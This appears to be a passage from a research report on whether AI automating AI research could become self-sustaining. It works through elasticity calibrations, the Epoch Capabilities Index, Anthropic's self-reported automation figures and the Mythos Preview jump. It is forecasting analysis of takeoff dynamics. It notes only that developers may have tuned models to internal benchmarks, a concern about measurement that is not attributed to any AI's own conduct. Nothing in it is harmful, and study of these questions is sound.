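| 2.4 | 10.3 years | 3.2 months | 2.2-fold | 97% |

Lowering r from 1.2 to 0.8 halves the progress made in the first year and makes three years of progress take almost four times as long. The chance of making three years of progress within one year falls from 68 to 21 per cent. Both percentages come from varying only the initial speed-up and holding the other inputs at their medians, so they differ from the full simulation's 57 per cent.

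The two cases differ much less in the early months. The first year's worth of AI progress takes 2.7 months if r starts at 1.2 and 3.7 months if it starts at 0.8. Two years' worth takes 5 months in the first case and almost 11 in the second. Even if r starts at 0.8, AI improves at about twice its recent pace over the first 12 months, without any new chips.

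## The 2026 calibration: is AI progress already sustaining itself?

The Forethought simulation starts on the day AI systems take over all of a laboratory's research. In 2026, AI systems were doing only part of it. Cunningham and colleagues asked that September whether this was already enough to make AI progress speed up by itself. Their rough answer was no, although the feedback seemed to be getting stronger.

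They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI capabilities would keep growing faster even if human staff, chips and other outside inputs stayed constant. This can happen before AI systems do all the research, and full automation doesn't guarantee it.

### Why r above 1 is no longer enough

The feedback runs in a circle. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by an elasticity:

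- the return to research, or how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent;
- the response of research effort to a rise in AI capability;
- the response of AI capability to a rise in algorithmic efficiency.

The Jones equation implies that progress sustains its own acceleration if the three numbers multiply to more than 1. When efficiency rises by 1 per cent, further progress gets β per cent slower because research has become harder. The same rise makes AI more capable, which increases research effort by e per cent and speeds progress up by λ × e per cent. The speed-up exceeds the slowdown if λ × e is above β, which is the same as (λ/β) × e being above 1. Here λ/β is r, and e is the product of the other two numbers.

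The older test looked only at r because it assumed full automation, where e is 1. As long as people and experiments supply much of the effort, e can be far lower. With an r of 1.5 and an e of 0.5, the product is 0.75, so progress would fade on fixed inputs. With an r of 0.8, progress would accelerate if e were 1.3, which is possible if better algorithms make AI researchers smarter as well as cheaper to run.

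The test of r alone is still useful for the period after full automation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) apply it this way in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, using values of r from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared.

### The inputs and the 15 per cent threshold

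Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They treat each point as the same proportional gain in capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

| Input | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 3x a year | Pre-training estimate by Ho and colleagues |
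| Growth of laboratory staff | 3x a year | Top of the 2–3x range for 2022–2025 |
| Growth of experimental compute | 3x a year | Rounded from 3.3x for the world's AI chips |
| Growth of compute for running AI researchers | Left out | Spending unknown, probably small until recently |
| Return to research (r) | ln 3 / ln 3 = 1 | Growth of efficiency divided by growth of effort |
| Response of capability to efficiency | 6.5 | Index scores compared with training compute across models |
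| Response of research effort to capability | Unknown | The calibration solves for it |

The 6.5 means that multiplying training compute by 2.72 (an increase of one in its natural logarithm) goes with a gain of 6.5 index points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that raising algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as raising compute by the same factor, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

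If r is 1, the product reaches 1 when each index point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

They then estimated how much each point has actually raised productivity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential trial found it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its staff said using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9 per cent a point.

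The three terms multiply to about 0.56. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which raises research effort by 48 per cent, but effort must rise by 100 per cent for the next doubling to arrive as quickly. To meet the condition over those 16 points, research effort would have had to rise almost 12-fold.

### How easily the answer changes

The threshold depends most on the estimate of efficiency growth. This table replaces the 3x figure with others that Cunningham and colleagues list, and keeps the remaining inputs the same.

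| Efficiency growth a year | r | Gain in research effort needed per index point | Product of the three terms at 9% a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (small models) | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.5x (frontier models, pre-training) | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3x (pre-training) | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5x (all stages) | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10x (all stages) | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

If efficiency grows 10x a year, the answer becomes yes, but that row doesn't fit well with the rest of the calibration. Training compute has grown by 4–5x a year. If efficiency had grown 10x a year, and each had added 6.5 points per natural logarithm, the index would have gained about 25 points a year. Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, closer to the 17 that efficiency growth of 3x would imply. If 10x is right, efficiency must add fewer index points than assumed. Fitting the response to the observed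 rise lowers the response from 6.5 to about 3.7 and raises the threshold back to 13 per cent, above the estimated 9.

If the spread of AI assistants has raised the growth of research input to 3.8x a year, the threshold is 19 per cent.

The 9 per cent is probably too high. The fourfold figure comes from people judging their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points would be 2 to 4 per cent a point. The fourfold figure also describes staff productivity, while research needs computing power too. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises the total only 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent a point.

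Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the overall pace of progress by making staff more productive would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times what it observed. The post's author guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. If each doubling of productivity speeds up progress by the same percentage, a true fourfold gain would speed it up by about 30 per cent on Anthropic's estimate and about 80 per cent on the author's. An 80 per cent speed-up should be visible in the index, so either the staff survey is too optimistic or working speed matters less than the author thinks.

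Research budgets give another way to estimate the missing term, the response of research effort to capability. A laboratory can get more AI labour by running more copies of a model or by making the model better. Older estimates imply that improving the model by one index point adds as much labour as running roughly 15 to 30 per cent more copies. The response is that percentage times the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. At 30 per cent, the share would have to be about half for the response to reach 0.154. At 15 per cent, even the whole budget would not be enough. No laboratory publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that the older estimates are out of date and combine two studies of different tasks and models.

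In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) finds a similar rule for research in general. In the short run, making machines 1 per cent better speeds up progress by 1 per cent times their share of research spending. The effect grows as machines take over more tasks. It shrinks as they get better at the tasks they already do, because the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck.

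This is one reason to expect the response to rise, and an average over 16 points may hide a recent increase. If the first 8 points raised research effort by a quarter, the last 8 must have raised it 3.2-fold to reach the fourfold total. That is a response of 0.145 per point, just short of the threshold. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, write that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. They cite the paper by Cunningham's team for this, so their statement isn't independent confirmation.

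### Accelerations that stay partial

The feedback depends only on the abilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from the broad capabilities that make AI useful in the rest of the economy. Training an AI on a task is easier when a computer can check the answer, as it can for programming, much of mathematics and the speed of an algorithm. AI systems might therefore get better at improving algorithms while making slow progress in messier work. Chan's team cites biology as a field where AI may have to learn from slow, expensive experiments.

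Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency still improves them. Suppose that for every 1 per cent gain in efficiency, the growth rate of efficiency rises by 0.1 per cent, but the benefit of further gains to broad capabilities shrinks by 0.2 per cent. The growth rate of broad capabilities then falls by 0.1 per cent, even though efficiency is growing faster. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, but that a narrow system might discover a much better way for AI to learn from few examples, which could make progress broad again.

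Acceleration could also come in spurts. An AI model's computing cost is the sum of several parts, and AI researchers may be good at reducing only some of them. Suppose two parts each make up half the cost. Making one part ten times as efficient makes the whole 1.8 times as efficient. Making that part a hundred times as efficient raises the total only to 1.98, and improving that part alone can never bring it to 2. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient.

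According to Cunningham and colleagues, when METR tested AI agents on speeding up GPT-2 training, the agents found cheap gains at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People who had worked on the same problem needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about AI agents in general.

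### When AI pays for its own chips

The calibration holds the number of chips fixed, but in practice more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback together with a second kind, in which research in one field makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds together outweigh the rising difficulty of research. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, or infinite growth in the model, within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result if automation spreads fast enough.

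Cunningham and colleagues give a simplified condition in which three parts must add up to more than 1: the core feedback, already calculated at 0.56; the money that buys more training compute and data; and the money that buys more compute for research. They did not put numbers on this version, but their figures allow a rough illustration that leaves out data. If r is 1 and chips are two-thirds of research spending, the last two parts together add about 0.11 to the total for every 1 per cent that an index point adds to the money available. The total then passes 1 if a point adds 4 per cent or more.

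Across the whole economy, the money adds almost nothing to the total yet. More than 5,000 executives surveyed in 2026 expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8 per cent over three years. If the index rises 14 points a year, that is about 0.02 per cent per point, so the total stays at 0.56.

The result is very different for a single AI laboratory. Laboratory revenue has grown about 3x a year, or roughly 8 per cent per point. If better models caused all of that growth, the total would be 1.4. If they caused half of it, the total would be almost exactly 1. These totals overstate the feedback for at least two reasons. The laboratories compete for a limited supply of chips, so a laboratory that doubles its spending on chips gets less than twice as many. Also, investors provide most of the money the laboratories spend, and they may stop.

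Buying chips and building data centres also takes longer than changing software, and local opposition can stop data centres from being built. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Most of the evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research comes from the laboratories themselves. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, all of them self-reported:

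| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code written by AI | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | About 8 times as many, second quarter of 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision | About 1%, early 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Research decisions on which AI did better than people | 50%, models from 2025 | 64%, Mythos Preview in April 2026 |

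For the third row, Anthropic divided its work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each. It published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

None of these figures measures the missing term. Even if eight times as much code meant eight times as much research, the response would be below the 12-fold rise the condition requires. Code is also a poor measure of research, since AI makes it easy to write code that adds little.

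Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is already speeding up the company's work but cannot yet design and develop its own successor. Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, thinks even this overstates the evidence. He argues that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control, and that general AI will require new ideas. The results on research decisions are some evidence against such a narrow reading, though they too come from Anthropic's own test.

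The gains are also uneven. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6, still fails some of the company's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

### The capabilities index and the Mythos jump

An acceleration strong enough to sustain itself should eventually make the index rise faster. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI does see a faster trend, but dates its start to early 2024. That was a year before Claude Code existed, so coding agents can't have caused the change. Since September 2024 the index has risen steadily, by about 14 points a year, while laboratories kept adding staff and chips. If those inputs had stayed fixed, the index would presumably have risen more slowly.

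The most striking exception was Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post, reports the trend in Anthropic's own version of the index before and after recent models. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the index's growth increases from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it increases from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, but this second result depends heavily on Mythos Preview, which gained about 8 points in two months.

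*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also gives reasons for doubt. Mythos Preview may simply be a larger model than its predecessors, in which case the jump reflects more computing power and the old pace could return. Anthropic may also have tuned its models to its internal benchmarks. The writer Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert the Mythos score to Epoch AI's public scale and got a less impressive result. The post reports Naam's calculation without verifying it and notes that at least one older score in it didn't match the public figure.

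Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year uses data up to 1 September 2026, almost five months after Mythos Preview, so the jump did not start a lasting trend of 67 points a year, or even 29. Based on evidence from earlier in the year, Todd similarly thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough for a large acceleration. However, computing prices might have been rising, as one would expect if algorithms were improving quickly compared with the supply of chips.

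### A newer calibration with two thresholds

Tadepalli published a different calibration on 27 October 2026. He treats AI research as a collection of tasks that cannot easily replace one another. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each unit of computing power does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power must cover more and more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs both to improve fast enough, and each has its own version of r that must be above 1.

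He divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 a year, and gets 1.07. Both rates are in natural logarithms. He bases the 0.92 figure mainly on the decline in the computation needed to run models.

The capability figure starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that an AI model completes half the time. Four steps turn it into a version of r:

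1. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is growth of 1.93 a year in natural logarithms.
2. Software accounts for 46 per cent of that growth, and larger training runs for the rest.
3. The mix of task lengths in METR's tests implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. The human share therefore shrinks 1.31 times as fast as the horizon grows.
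4. Dividing by staff growth, and by 0.39 to allow for how poorly one task replaces another, gives (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86), or about 3.45.

Both numbers are above 1, but the first only barely. When Tadepalli varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulated cases. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37 per cent, only the capability condition failed in 7 per cent, and both failed in the other 7 per cent. He warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak.

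Tadepalli's result is compatible with the "not yet" from Cunningham's team, because they ask whether the feedback is strong enough today and he asks whether it would eventually become strong enough if recent trends continued. The two answers can differ widely. If Anthropic's 26 per cent were the share of tasks AI could do in his model, even unlimited computing power would raise research output only 2.2-fold, because people would still have to do the rest.

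The model leaves out experimental compute, so it may understate how hard acceleration is. If AI becomes far better than people at choosing research directions, the model counts this only as a gain in efficiency on that task. It also never reaches full automation.

As in the September calibration, the answer depends mostly on how fast efficiency is growing. Tadepalli pooled four estimates that range from 1.1x to 3.2x a year. An explosion never happens in the fifth of his simulations where efficiency grows slowest, but it happens 85 per cent of the time in the fifth where efficiency grows fastest.
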